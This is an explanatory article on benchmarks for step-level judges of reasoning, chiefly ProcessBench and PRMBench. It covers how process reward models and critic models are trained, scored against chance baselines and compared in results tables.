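# Benchmarks for step-level judges outside mathematics

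## What a step judge is and how it is scored

A step judge is a model that scores or labels the individual steps of a piece of reasoning, or the individual actions of an AI agent. Large language models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard problem, and one mistake can make the later steps wrong. Developers use step judges to find these mistakes, to pick the best of several attempts, and to supply rewards during training. Most early work dealt with school and competition mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. It is much less clear whether the same judges work well in chemistry, law or web browsing, so researchers have built benchmarks to find out.

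### Two examples

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use a small algebra problem to show what a step is. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? A language model might write:

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 14.
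6. So x = 7.

The answer should be 14. Steps 1 to 5 are sound and step 6 is wrong. A judge that scores each step between 0 and 1 should give each of the first five steps a score close to 1 and step 6 a score close to 0.

With agents, the thing to judge is a trajectory, the full record of a run: the instruction, the agent's actions (often with its stated reasons), and what the environment returned after each one, such as a screenshot. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, describe a run on a test shopping site where the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. In outline:

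1. The agent finds the right product, a box of Cocoa Puffs.
2. It adds the box to the cart.
3. It tells the user which cereal it has found, and stops.

A step judge should mark the first two steps as correct and the third as wrong, because the agent never paid. The judge in that study was a language model that gave one verdict on the whole run, and it wrongly reported that the agent had bought the cereal.

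The mistake here is an omission, and the agent's last message may be entirely true. Agents are often difficult to judge in this way, because the correctness of a single action is less clear-cut than that of an algebraic step, which either follows or does not. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers have to estimate an action's correctness from the eventual outcome. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, defines a bad action as one that lowers the probability that the run will succeed, so that the agent needs extra actions to repair the damage.

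### Process reward models, outcome reward models and critics

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step for correctness or usefulness. An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained only on final results and gives one score to a whole solution or run. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the two disagree. In the problem, an arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. One solution correctly gave the thirteenth term as −18. Another ended at −8 because its second step gave the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d, where d is the difference between neighbouring terms. The PRM scored the faulty step at 0.53 and the later steps shown at 0.38, while the steps shown from the correct solution all got 0.85 or more. The ORM scored the wrong solution higher, by 0.84 to 0.73. As printed,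 the correct solution also has an error in its second step, 108 + 30d instead of 108 + 15d, and the PRM gave that step 0.85. The error may be a misprint.

A critic model is a general language model that the user prompts to go through a solution and find the errors. It has had no special training for this task. Critics used to be easy to distinguish from PRMs, because PRMs produced numbers and critics produced text. However, *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing class of generative PRMs, which write a critique of a step before scoring it. These PRMs still differ from critics because they are trained for the task.

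### Where the training labels come from

Training a PRM requires many labelled steps, and one way to get them is to pay people. Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and asked human labellers to mark each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for doubtful cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. In nearly all of the data, the labellers stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly chose solutions with a wrong answer that their best PRM so far had rated highly, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. The sample is therefore not random, and only 14% of the solutions they collected end in a correct answer, although 73% of the steps are correct.

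Labelling on this scale is expensive, and Wang and colleagues replaced the people with a sampling procedure, Monte Carlo estimation. To label a step, a second model (the "completer") continues the solution from that point several times, eight in their main dataset, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

- The soft estimate is the number of continuations that reach the right answer, divided by the number of all continuations.
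- The hard estimate is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

If seven of eight continuations from step 5 of the fraction problem arrive at 14, the soft estimate is 7/8, or 0.875, and the hard estimate is 1, which is reasonable. Step 6 makes the false claim that x = 7. Most continuations from it will repeat the 7, but one of the eight might check the result, notice that 7/14 is not 2/5, and correct it. The soft estimate is then 0.125, which is still low, but the hard estimate is 1, so a wrong step enters the training data labelled as right. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes this failure. *Athena* (2025) points out that a strong completer can reach the right answer from a wrong step, while a weak one may fail from a right step.

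Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard estimates. They compared the hard labels with human labels on 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the two matched 86% of the time with four continuations per step. Agreement fell with more continuations, as expected if each extra attempt is another chance to repair a mistake.

Both methods favour mathematics. PRM800K uses mathematics problems by choice, whereas Monte Carlo estimation needs a final answer that a program can check, and a legal argument has none. To estimate labels for an agent's steps, the completer would also have to restart from the middle of the run, with the website or file system in the same state each time. Many of the PRMs that appear in benchmarks are therefore math-trained, meaning that their step labels came only from mathematics problems.

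### From best-of-N to four kinds of question

For some time researchers tested PRMs mainly by best-of-N. A generator model writes N solutions to a problem, the judge scores them, and the top-scoring one counts as the answer. This requires combining the step scores into a single score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores together, and Wang and colleagues took the lowest one. Multiplying penalizes long solutions. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, and twenty give 0.36. A variant, weighted majority voting, adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions reach 14 with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and one reaches 7 with a score of 0.7, then best-of-N picks 7 and weighted voting picks 14.

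Lightman and colleagues also tested best-of-N slightly outside mathematics, on recent American school exams, with 100 solutions per problem. On 60 chemistry problems, their PRM chose a correct answer 80.0% of the time, against 68.9% for the ORM and 71.7% for an ordinary majority vote. The PRM was also ahead on 45 physics problems. However, they wrote that they did not know how well their results would generalize beyond mathematics. Best-of-N is also an indirect test, because a judge can pick solutions with the right answer and still miss bad steps in them. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) compared the best-of-8 results of seven PRMs with their scores on labelled steps and found practically no relation between the two.

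Newer benchmarks compare the judge's output directly with labels, and they use four formats.

In the first-error format, the judge reads a whole solution and identifies the earliest wrong step, or reports that there is none. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this format because the correctness of later steps is debatable. For example, if step 4 gives x = 2 where it should give x = 3, and step 5 handles the 2 correctly, it is unclear whether step 5 should count as right. A critic can answer with a step number, but a PRM that outputs scores needs a threshold below which a step counts as wrong, and the choice of threshold affects the result.

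Other benchmarks, such as PRMBench, require a label for every step. To build PRMBench, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, so they knew where the errors were, including those after the first.

A third format suits agents, whose actions are hard to call right or wrong in isolation. The judge sees the run so far and several candidates for the next action, and picks the best. Each item in *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has one correct action and one plausible but incorrect one. A PRM that can only score one action at a time can still be tested this way by scoring both actions and comparing the scores.

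Finally, the judge may have to assess the whole trajectory. For AgentRewardBench, experts answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 1,302 web agent trajectories: whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it repeated the same actions in a loop.

ProcessBench consists of mathematics problems, and PRMBench is also mathematical apart from a science supplement in its appendix. AgentRewardBench is not mathematical, but it has no step labels. A good score on any of them therefore does not show that a model can judge steps outside mathematics. A verdict on the whole run does not determine the step labels either, since failed runs contain good actions and successful runs contain bad ones, and the annotators for CUARewardBench deliberately marked both.

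### Precision, recall and chance

Suppose a judge labels 100 steps, of which 20 are really wrong. It flags 25 steps as wrong, and 15 of those flags are justified. Precision is the share of flags that are justified, 15/25 or 60%. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the judge caught, 15/20 or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

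The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a judge cannot make up for very low recall with high precision. Plain accuracy penalizes low recall less. This judge labels 85 of the 100 steps correctly, but a judge that never flags anything would still label 80 correctly.

Benchmarks differ in what they count as a positive. In the example it is a wrong step, but in AgentRewardBench it is a successful run, so precision there means the share of "success" verdicts that are true. ProcessBench uses the name F1 for the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions that contain an error and accuracy on solutions that do not. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that, on grade-school problems, the Math-Shepherd PRM was right on 32.4% of the flawed solutions and 91.7% of the sound ones, which gives an F1 of 47.9, well below the ordinary average of 62.

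Whether 47.9 is a bad score depends on the chance level, which is the score a judge would get with no information about correctness. When the judge chooses between two actions, a result "near chance" is one near 50%. With four candidates, the chance level is 25%.

The first error is harder to identify by luck. A seven-step solution allows eight answers (any of the steps, or "no error"), so a judge that picks one at random is right one time in eight. A PRM that flips a coin at every step does far worse on a sound solution, since it has to pass all seven steps, which happens once in 128 tries. So 47.9 is a weak score but far above chance.

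The chance level for F1 on individual steps depends on how common errors are. The average solution in PRMBench has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 (about 16%) are wrong. Precision for whole runs likewise depends on how often the agent succeeds. Experts in Lù and colleagues' study judged that an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in 42% of its runs on WebArena, a set of everyday web tasks, and in 18% on the office tasks of WorkArena++. The scores below are calculated from these figures.

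| Task and measure | Judge without information | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two actions, accuracy | Flips a coin | 50% |
| First error in seven steps, ProcessBench's F1 | Picks one of the eight answers at random | 12.5% |
| The same, with the error at step 3 | Flips a coin at every step | about 1.5% |
| The same | Always answers "no error" | 0% |
| Every step, 16% wrong, F1 on wrong steps | Flips a coin at every step | about 24% |
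| The same | Calls every step wrong | about 27% |
| Whole run, WebArena, precision | Calls every run a success | 42% |
| Whole run, WorkArena++, precision | Calls every run a success | 18% |

A precision of 45% would therefore be almost uninformative on the WebArena runs but quite informative on the WorkArena++ runs, even though the same agent produced both.

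## ProcessBench: finding the first error in a mathematical solution

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, each labeled with the first wrong step. Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team published it in 2024, and it has become a standard test for PRMs. Because it covers only mathematics, it can serve as a baseline for benchmarks in other subjects.

### The task

The judge receives a problem and a solution in n steps, numbered from 0 to n − 1. It must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if all the steps are correct. An answer counts only if it matches the label exactly.

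One problem asks for the angle between 0° and 180° that has the same cosine as 568°. A small Qwen model began its solution like this:

- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The label is 2 because step 2 gets a sign wrong. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, and cos 208° is about −0.88 while cos(−28°) is about +0.88. Cosine's symmetry about 180° gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which leads to the right answer, 152°. One of the critics in the study, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, found the error by testing θ = 30°, where cos 150° and cos 30° have opposite signs.

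Step 3 applies a true rule to a false result, so it is debatable whether the step counts as correct, and the label does not settle this. Because ProcessBench labels only the first error, it cannot measure whether a judge would notice a second, independent mistake later in the solution.

### How the solutions and labels came about

The problems in ProcessBench come from four public test sets. The benchmark has 400 solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 1,000 to competition problems from MATH. It also has 1,000 solutions each for OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, whose problems are mostly at the level of mathematical Olympiads. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Zheng and colleagues did not use the weaker models for the two hardest sets.

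A step number is only useful if the solution is divided into sensible steps. Language models usually separate steps with blank lines, but some of the twelve models put one after almost every sentence, and others wrote long paragraphs containing several steps. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones. The model changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and they dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

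The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an examination first, but they still hesitated over Olympiad problems that they did not know how to solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions, which the judges do not see. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three annotators gave the same answer. Errors included wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. This last category is broad and probably matters most on the hardest problems, where a solution can state something true without justifying it.

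### The score, and what guessing would earn

Zheng and colleagues compute an F1 score for each of the four sets. This score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four F1 scores.

Always answering "no error" earns an F1 of 0, and so does flagging a step in every solution. For a solution with n steps, a judge that picks one of the n + 1 possible answers at random has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being right, whether or not the solution contains an error. If flawed solutions have a steps on average and sound ones have b, the judge's F1 is approximately the harmonic mean of 1/(a + 1) and 1/(b + 1), or 2/(a + b + 2). For GSM8K this is 2/(5.3 + 5.1 + 2), or 16%.

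| Set | Mean steps, flawed solutions | Mean steps, sound solutions | F1 of a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 5.1 | 16% |
| MATH | 6.8 | 6.0 | 14% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 8.7 | 10% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 7.4 | 11% |

These figures are slightly too low, because solutions vary in length and the short ones are easier to guess. A blind judge can also do better than uniform guessing. On OlympiadBench, a judge that answers "no error" a quarter of the time and otherwise picks a random step is right on 25% of the sound solutions and about 8% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 12.6%. It could also favor the early steps, where errors cluster. A score in the low teens on the two hardest sets is therefore not evidence of skill.

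### Results in 2024

The table shows a selection of the original results. The first four judges are PRMs and the last three are critics. The RLHFlow and Skywork PRMs are named after the groups that released them. QwQ and OpenAI's o1-mini are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
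| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 28.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

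The RLHFlow PRM did little better than guessing on OlympiadBench. It accepted 43.1% of the correct solutions and located 8.2% of the errors. A judge that answered "no error" at random 43.1% of the time and otherwise picked a random step would locate about 6.4% of the errors.

Skywork-PRM-7B did well on grade-school problems but scored almost 50 points lower on harder ones. Zheng and colleagues had set its threshold to the value that worked best on GSM8K, which may have lowered its scores on the harder sets. But when they chose the best threshold for each set separately, its F1 rose only to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and 23.1 on Omni-MATH.

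Math-trained PRMs thus failed on harder problems even within mathematics. The exception is the fourth PRM in the table, which Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels of PRM800K after removing the problems that also occur in ProcessBench. It too was trained only on competition problems from MATH, but its score dropped much less on the Olympiad-level sets. Its base model averaged only 19.9 when prompted as a critic without this training.

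Critic models varied far more than PRMs, and the weak ones failed in opposite ways. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted 99.1% of the sound solutions but located only 2.1% of the errors, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted 1.5% of the sound solutions and located 32.4% of the errors. Their F1 scores, 4.1 and 2.8, were both lower than a uniform guess would get.

The comparison between critics is not quite even, because the open models used a majority vote over eight attempts, while GPT-4o and o1-mini had one attempt each. Voting raised QwQ's F1 on OlympiadBench from 34.6 to 57.8. Even so, o1-mini led with its single attempt.

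### Right answers with wrong steps

Zheng and colleagues chose the solutions so that half of those in each set had a correct final answer. The annotators still found at least one wrong step in some of the solutions with a correct answer: 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% (259 of 500) on Omni-MATH.

These rates differ from those a user of the models would have seen, because the researchers balanced the sample between stronger and weaker models. Some of the errors may also be gaps in the justification rather than false statements. But the rate rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and it is hard to see how the selection could have caused that.

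The finding is a problem for Monte Carlo estimation, which labels a step by checking whether continuations from it reach the right answer. If models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, then reaching it is weak evidence that the step was correct. Zheng and colleagues argue that this could invalidate many of the labels, particularly on hard problems. They also argue that the labels depend heavily on the model that writes the solutions and so may not carry over to steps from other models. Later work supports both points. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, describe such labels as a measure of a step's usefulness rather than its correctness, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls them noisy and highly sensitive to the choice of sampling model.

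The original results are only weak evidence for the argument, because the PRMs in the table differ in their base models as well as their labels. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* compares two more similar PRMs, both built on 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 models. The one trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 41.1 on ProcessBench, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels averaged 26.6. On OlympiadBench, they scored 34.2 and 9.8, and the lower score is no better than guessing.

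On GSM8K the order was reversed, with 34.0 for the human labels and 48.9 for the Monte Carlo labels. This is consistent with the argument, since solutions to grade-school problems rarely reach the right answer through wrong steps. A simpler explanation is that Math-Shepherd's training data include grade-school problems and PRM800K's do not.

### Scores since 2024

PRMs improved quickly in 2025. The Qwen team's next ones, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a 72-billion-parameter version, scored 73.5 and 78.3. Their labels combine Monte Carlo estimation with a language model's judgments, so Monte Carlo labels can apparently still be useful if something else checks them. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM to check each step for calculation errors and inconsistencies before scoring it. Trained on only the PRM800K solutions, with the same base model as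 Zheng and colleagues' PRM, it scored 65.2, compared with 56.5 for theirs. With additional data, it scored 69.5.

Other PRMs write out an analysis before judging a step. *GenPRM* (2025) describes one with 7 billion parameters that outscored Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B when it could vote over several attempts. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives its PRM the steps after the one being judged, along with the PRM's own verdicts on earlier steps. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8, higher than the other PRMs in the paper's comparison, which leaves out the two Qwen PRMs from 2025.

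These newer PRMs no longer score much lower on hard problems than on easy ones. Zhang and colleagues report that GenPRM-7B, trained on 23,000 examples, all from MATH, scored 73.7 on GSM8K and 73.8 on Omni-MATH. Training on easier mathematics therefore does not inevitably cause the steep drop seen in 2024.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM without human labels or known final answers, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step. The PRM averages about 48 over the four sets, well above Math-Shepherd's 31.5. But the same base model had already reached 52.2 in Zheng and colleagues' tests when used simply as a critic with eight votes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels.

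It is unclear how much a higher ProcessBench score helps in practice. Gadetsky and colleagues also had various PRMs choose the best of eight solutions on three sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 60.4% with Math-Shepherd's PRM and 60.6% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, though their ProcessBench scores differ by 42 points. Choosing a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 69.1%, so there was room for a larger difference.

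The most recent scores for critics come from *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports ProcessBench results alongside those from its own benchmark. The table lists them beside the PRM scores. The critics from 2026 used extended reasoning, which raised GPT-5.5's score from 72.7 to 80.1 but Gemini-3.8-flash's by only one point.

| Judge | Type | Average F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
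| o1-mini (2024) | Critic | 87.9 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | Critic | 84.4 | Sun and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Critic | 81.0 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Critic | 80.1 | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | Sun and colleagues |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 77.8 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPRM-14B | PRM | 75.8 | Zhang and colleagues |

o1-mini is unlikely to be a better judge of mathematics than GPT-5.5. Differences in prompts and settings between the studies may explain part of the gap in their scores. The strongest models may also now lose points mainly where they disagree with the annotators about the exact location of an error.

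*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this second explanation. Wu and colleagues scored judges on finding the exact step, on finding that step or one next to it, and on deciding whether the solution contains an error at all. The open model gpt-oss-120b got F1 scores of 80.3, 86.6 and 94.2, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max-Preview scored within about a point of it on each measure. These scores use a different definition of F1, so they are not comparable with the ones above. Allowing judges to be off by one step closes nearly half of the gap between the first and last scores. Wu and colleagues call ProcessBench saturated for detecting whether an error exists. They attribute this to the models that wrote the solutions, which did not reason at length and made fairly elementary mistakes.

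ProcessBench still separates weak judges from strong ones, but harder problems are now needed to separate the strong ones well. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent Olympiad-level problems, most of which require a proof. Experts labelled every step and counted a step as wrong if its justification was insufficient. On the first-error task, GPT-5 scored 69.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 39.3. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but only 2.5 here, because it accepted almost everything as correct.

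Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell 41 points, from 78.3 to 37.3, within mathematics, so a similar drop in chemistry or law would not by itself show that the change of subject caused it. Pandit and colleagues describe the score of 37.3 as far below random guessing, which they put at 50. That baseline is appropriate for a yes-or-no verdict on a single step. But their solutions average 9.3 steps, so guessing the location of the first error would score about 10, well below the model's score.

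## PRMBench: nine kinds of planted error

PRMBench tests whether a judge can recognize particular kinds of bad steps. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o plant these steps in correct solutions from PRM800K. The main set has 6,216 mathematics problems and 83,456 step labels. A supplement, PRMBench-STEM, covers physics, chemistry and biology.

### The nine categories

Song and colleagues wrote a separate GPT-4o prompt for each of eight kinds of error. The model could rewrite steps, add new ones or alter the question, and it had to list the steps that were now wrong. Volunteers checked a tenth of the results. The ninth category has no errors, and its alternative solutions come from the reasoning model QwQ.

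| Group | Category | What is wrong with the planted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | The solution does not need them |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | They lead back to an earlier point |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | They contradict established facts |
| Soundness | Step consistency | They contradict another step |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | They use a rule that holds elsewhere but not here |
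| Soundness | Confidence invariance | They state a falsehood with unwarranted certainty |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | They overlook a missing or necessary condition |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | They look right but contain a subtle falsehood |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | Nothing (all the steps are correct) |

One problem shows three of these categories. It asks how many dollars a million lire are worth if a gelato costs 1,200 lire in Italy and $1.50 in the United States. The answer is $1,250. The redundant version divides 1.50 by 1,200 twice. The empirically unsound version adds a 10% transaction fee that is not in the problem. The overconfident version reaches 1,250, then changes the answer to 12,500 after "a closer look".

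Another problem gives x² − x − 1 = 0 and asks for x³ − 2x + 1, which is 2. The circular version assumes that the answer is 2, substitutes x² = x + 1, and presents this as confirmation. The step-contradiction version uses x² = x − 1 after establishing x² = x + 1. The domain-inconsistency version replaces x³ with the cube root of x, citing a property of cubic roots. It is hard to think of a domain where that rule holds, so the boundaries between the categories seem loose.

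In the missing-condition example, the solution treats (√(x − 3))² = 5 as |x − 3| = 5 and gets both 8 and −2, although √(x − 3) has no real value at x = −2. In the deception example, the task is to prove a false statement about three-dimensional vectors. The solution does this by extending the mean value theorem, which is about functions that output a single number, to vectors. The theorem does hold for each component, but generally at a different point for each.

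A drawback of this method is that the errors GPT-4o plants may differ from the unintended errors in ProcessBench, which models made while solving problems.

### True steps with a "wrong" label

PRMBench counts a redundant step as an error even if it is true, whereas ProcessBench counts only mistaken or unjustified steps. The difference between a redundant step and a legitimate check can be small. In one multi-solution example, QwQ works out that a pencil costs 29 cents and then checks this against both of the problem's equations, which the judge should accept. The solution in the gelato example ends by repeating a multiplication as a check, and the judge should flag that step as redundant.

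True steps can also be labeled wrong outside the simplicity group. One problem asks for the product of four terms of the form 1 + cos θ, and the answer is 1/8. The original solution reduces this to a product of sines. GPT-4o then inserted a detour through the formula for the sum of two sines, which does not help with a product. Eight steps are labeled wrong, including the formula, a remark that the detour does not help, and the correct final answer. Gemini-2.0-thinking, a reasoning model used as a critic, approved five of the eight, and three of those five are true statements.

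### PRMScore and the baseline of 50

The benchmark's main measure, PRMScore, averages two F1 scores:

PRMScore = ½ × F1 on wrong steps + ½ × F1 on correct steps

Song and colleagues don't give values for the weights w₁ and w₂, but their detailed results fit one half each. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical benchmark that adopts the measure, states these weights. ReasonEval-7B, a PRM, has F1 scores of 29.3 and 90.8, which average about 60.

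Song and colleagues give 50 as the score for random guessing and describe the guesser as right on half the good steps and half the bad ones. With 16% of steps wrong, that judge would score about 43. A random judge reaches 50 only if the share of steps it flags equals the share that are wrong.

| Judge without information | PRMScore |
|---|---|
| Flags 16% of the steps at random | 50 |
| Flags nothing | 46 |
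| Flags half of the steps at random | 43 |
| Flags everything | 14 |

Random flagging scores at most 50 on average, so a score clearly above 50 is evidence of skill. A judge with some skill can still score below 50 if it flags far too often.

### Results on the main set

The table gives selected results, with the share of good steps each judge approved and the share of bad steps it caught. To save money, Song and colleagues ran o1-mini on only 394 problems.

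| Judge | Type | PRMScore | Good steps approved | Bad steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 47.0 | 51.5% | 61.1% |
| Llemma-oprm-7B | PRM | 50.3 | 69.9% | 36.1% |
| Llemma-MetaMath-7B | PRM | 50.5 | 75.6% | 27.7% |
| Llemma-PRM800k-7B | PRM | 52.0 | 66.4% | 48.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | PRM | 54.2 | 95.0% | 13.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | PRM | 60.1 | 95.5% | 21.2% |
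| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 65.5 | 95.4% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 68.2 | 93.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 66.8 | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| o1-mini | Critic | 68.8 | 86.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-thinking | Critic | 68.8 | 89.0% | 49.8% |

People did much better. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent judged 450 problems between them and scored 83.8.

The differences among the best models are too small to rank them reliably. GPT-4o's score varied with the prompt, from 66.8 with two worked examples to 68.1 with none.

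Math-Shepherd's PRM scores below 50 because it flags about half of all steps, though it still flags bad steps more often than good ones (61.1% against 48.5%). Llemma-MetaMath-7B scores higher but is closer to guessing, since it flags 27.7% of bad steps and 24.4% of good ones.

Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs are biased toward approval. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepts almost four out of five bad steps. On average, the 14 PRMs in the detailed results approve 82.4% of good steps and catch 35.5% of bad ones. The four proprietary critics approve slightly more of the good steps, 85.3%, but catch 55.2% of the bad ones. The Math-Shepherd and Llemma PRMs are exceptions to the bias, as they reject between a quarter and a half of the good steps.

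Part of the apparent bias also comes from which steps the benchmark counts as bad. The next table gives the share of bad steps caught in each category that contains them.

| Category | ReasonEval-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | 25.1% | 5.4% | 70.4% | 47.1% |
| Non-circular logic | 13.6% | 22.8% | 66.2% | 44.0% |
| Empirical soundness | 23.7% | 50.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
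| Step consistency | 29.4% | 54.5% | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Domain consistency | 23.8% | 58.7% | 80.4% | 77.2% |
| Confidence invariance | 29.0% | 64.1% | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | 15.4% | 24.1% | 34.7% | 28.0% |
| Deception resistance | 16.9% | 44.3% | 39.3% | 37.0% |

The large Qwen PRM catches more than half of the bad steps in each soundness category, and more of the overconfident errors than GPT-4o does. It accepts nearly all redundant steps, which is reasonable for a model trained to find mistakes. GPT-4o catches most of the redundant steps, but it also rejects a third of the good steps in that category. ReasonEval-7B tends to accept bad steps in every category.

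Missing conditions are hard for all four judges. This does not show in the paper's group averages because the sensitivity group includes the multi-solution category, where a judge that approves everything is always right. Gemini-2.0-thinking averages 75.3 on sensitivity, its highest group average. Without the multi-solution category, that average falls to 63.0, its lowest.

### Two scores for Skywork-PRM-7B

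The paper gives Skywork-PRM-7B a score of 36.2 in the main results but 65.1 in the detailed ones. The smaller Skywork PRM has a similar gap, with scores of 31.7 and 61.1.

At its lower score, Skywork-PRM-7B approves 30.1% of good steps and catches 79.7% of bad ones. At its higher score, it approves 88.5% of good steps and catches 42.7% of bad ones. A change in the PRM's threshold would have this kind of effect and is probably the explanation, though Song and colleagues do not give one. They also seem to have updated only some of their results, since the category-by-category results still have the old figures for four of the eight categories with errors.

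The higher score is more plausible, because the same PRM gets between 64 and 68 on each science subject in PRMBench-STEM. But PRMBench's public leaderboard lists the lower score, 36.2, and Pala and colleagues repeat it in their comparison. The lower score also affects the paper's statement that the average PRM scores 50.1, no better than guessing. With the newer Skywork scores, the same eleven PRMs average 55.4.

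### PRM800K-trained judges and newer scores

PRMs trained on PRM800K have an unfair advantage on PRMBench. Song and colleagues drew on both the training and test data of PRM800K, so such a PRM may already have seen the original version of a solution, with each step labeled as correct. It could then recognize the unchanged steps and pick out the planted ones because they are unfamiliar. Pisano and Navigli therefore exclude these PRMs from their PRMBench comparison.

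The size of the advantage is unknown, and having it does not guarantee a high score. Llemma-PRM800k-7B scored less than two points higher than the other two Llemma PRMs. A Qwen PRM trained only on PRM800K scored 58.3, about seven points below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

Exposure to PRM800K matters more for the best newer result among PRMs of this size. PathFinder-PRM-7B, Pala and colleagues' error-typing PRM, scored 67.7, and about 345,000 of its 400,000 training examples come from PRM800K. A version trained on those examples alone scored 65.0. The method may still explain much of the score, since the Qwen PRM that scored 58.3 had the same exposure.

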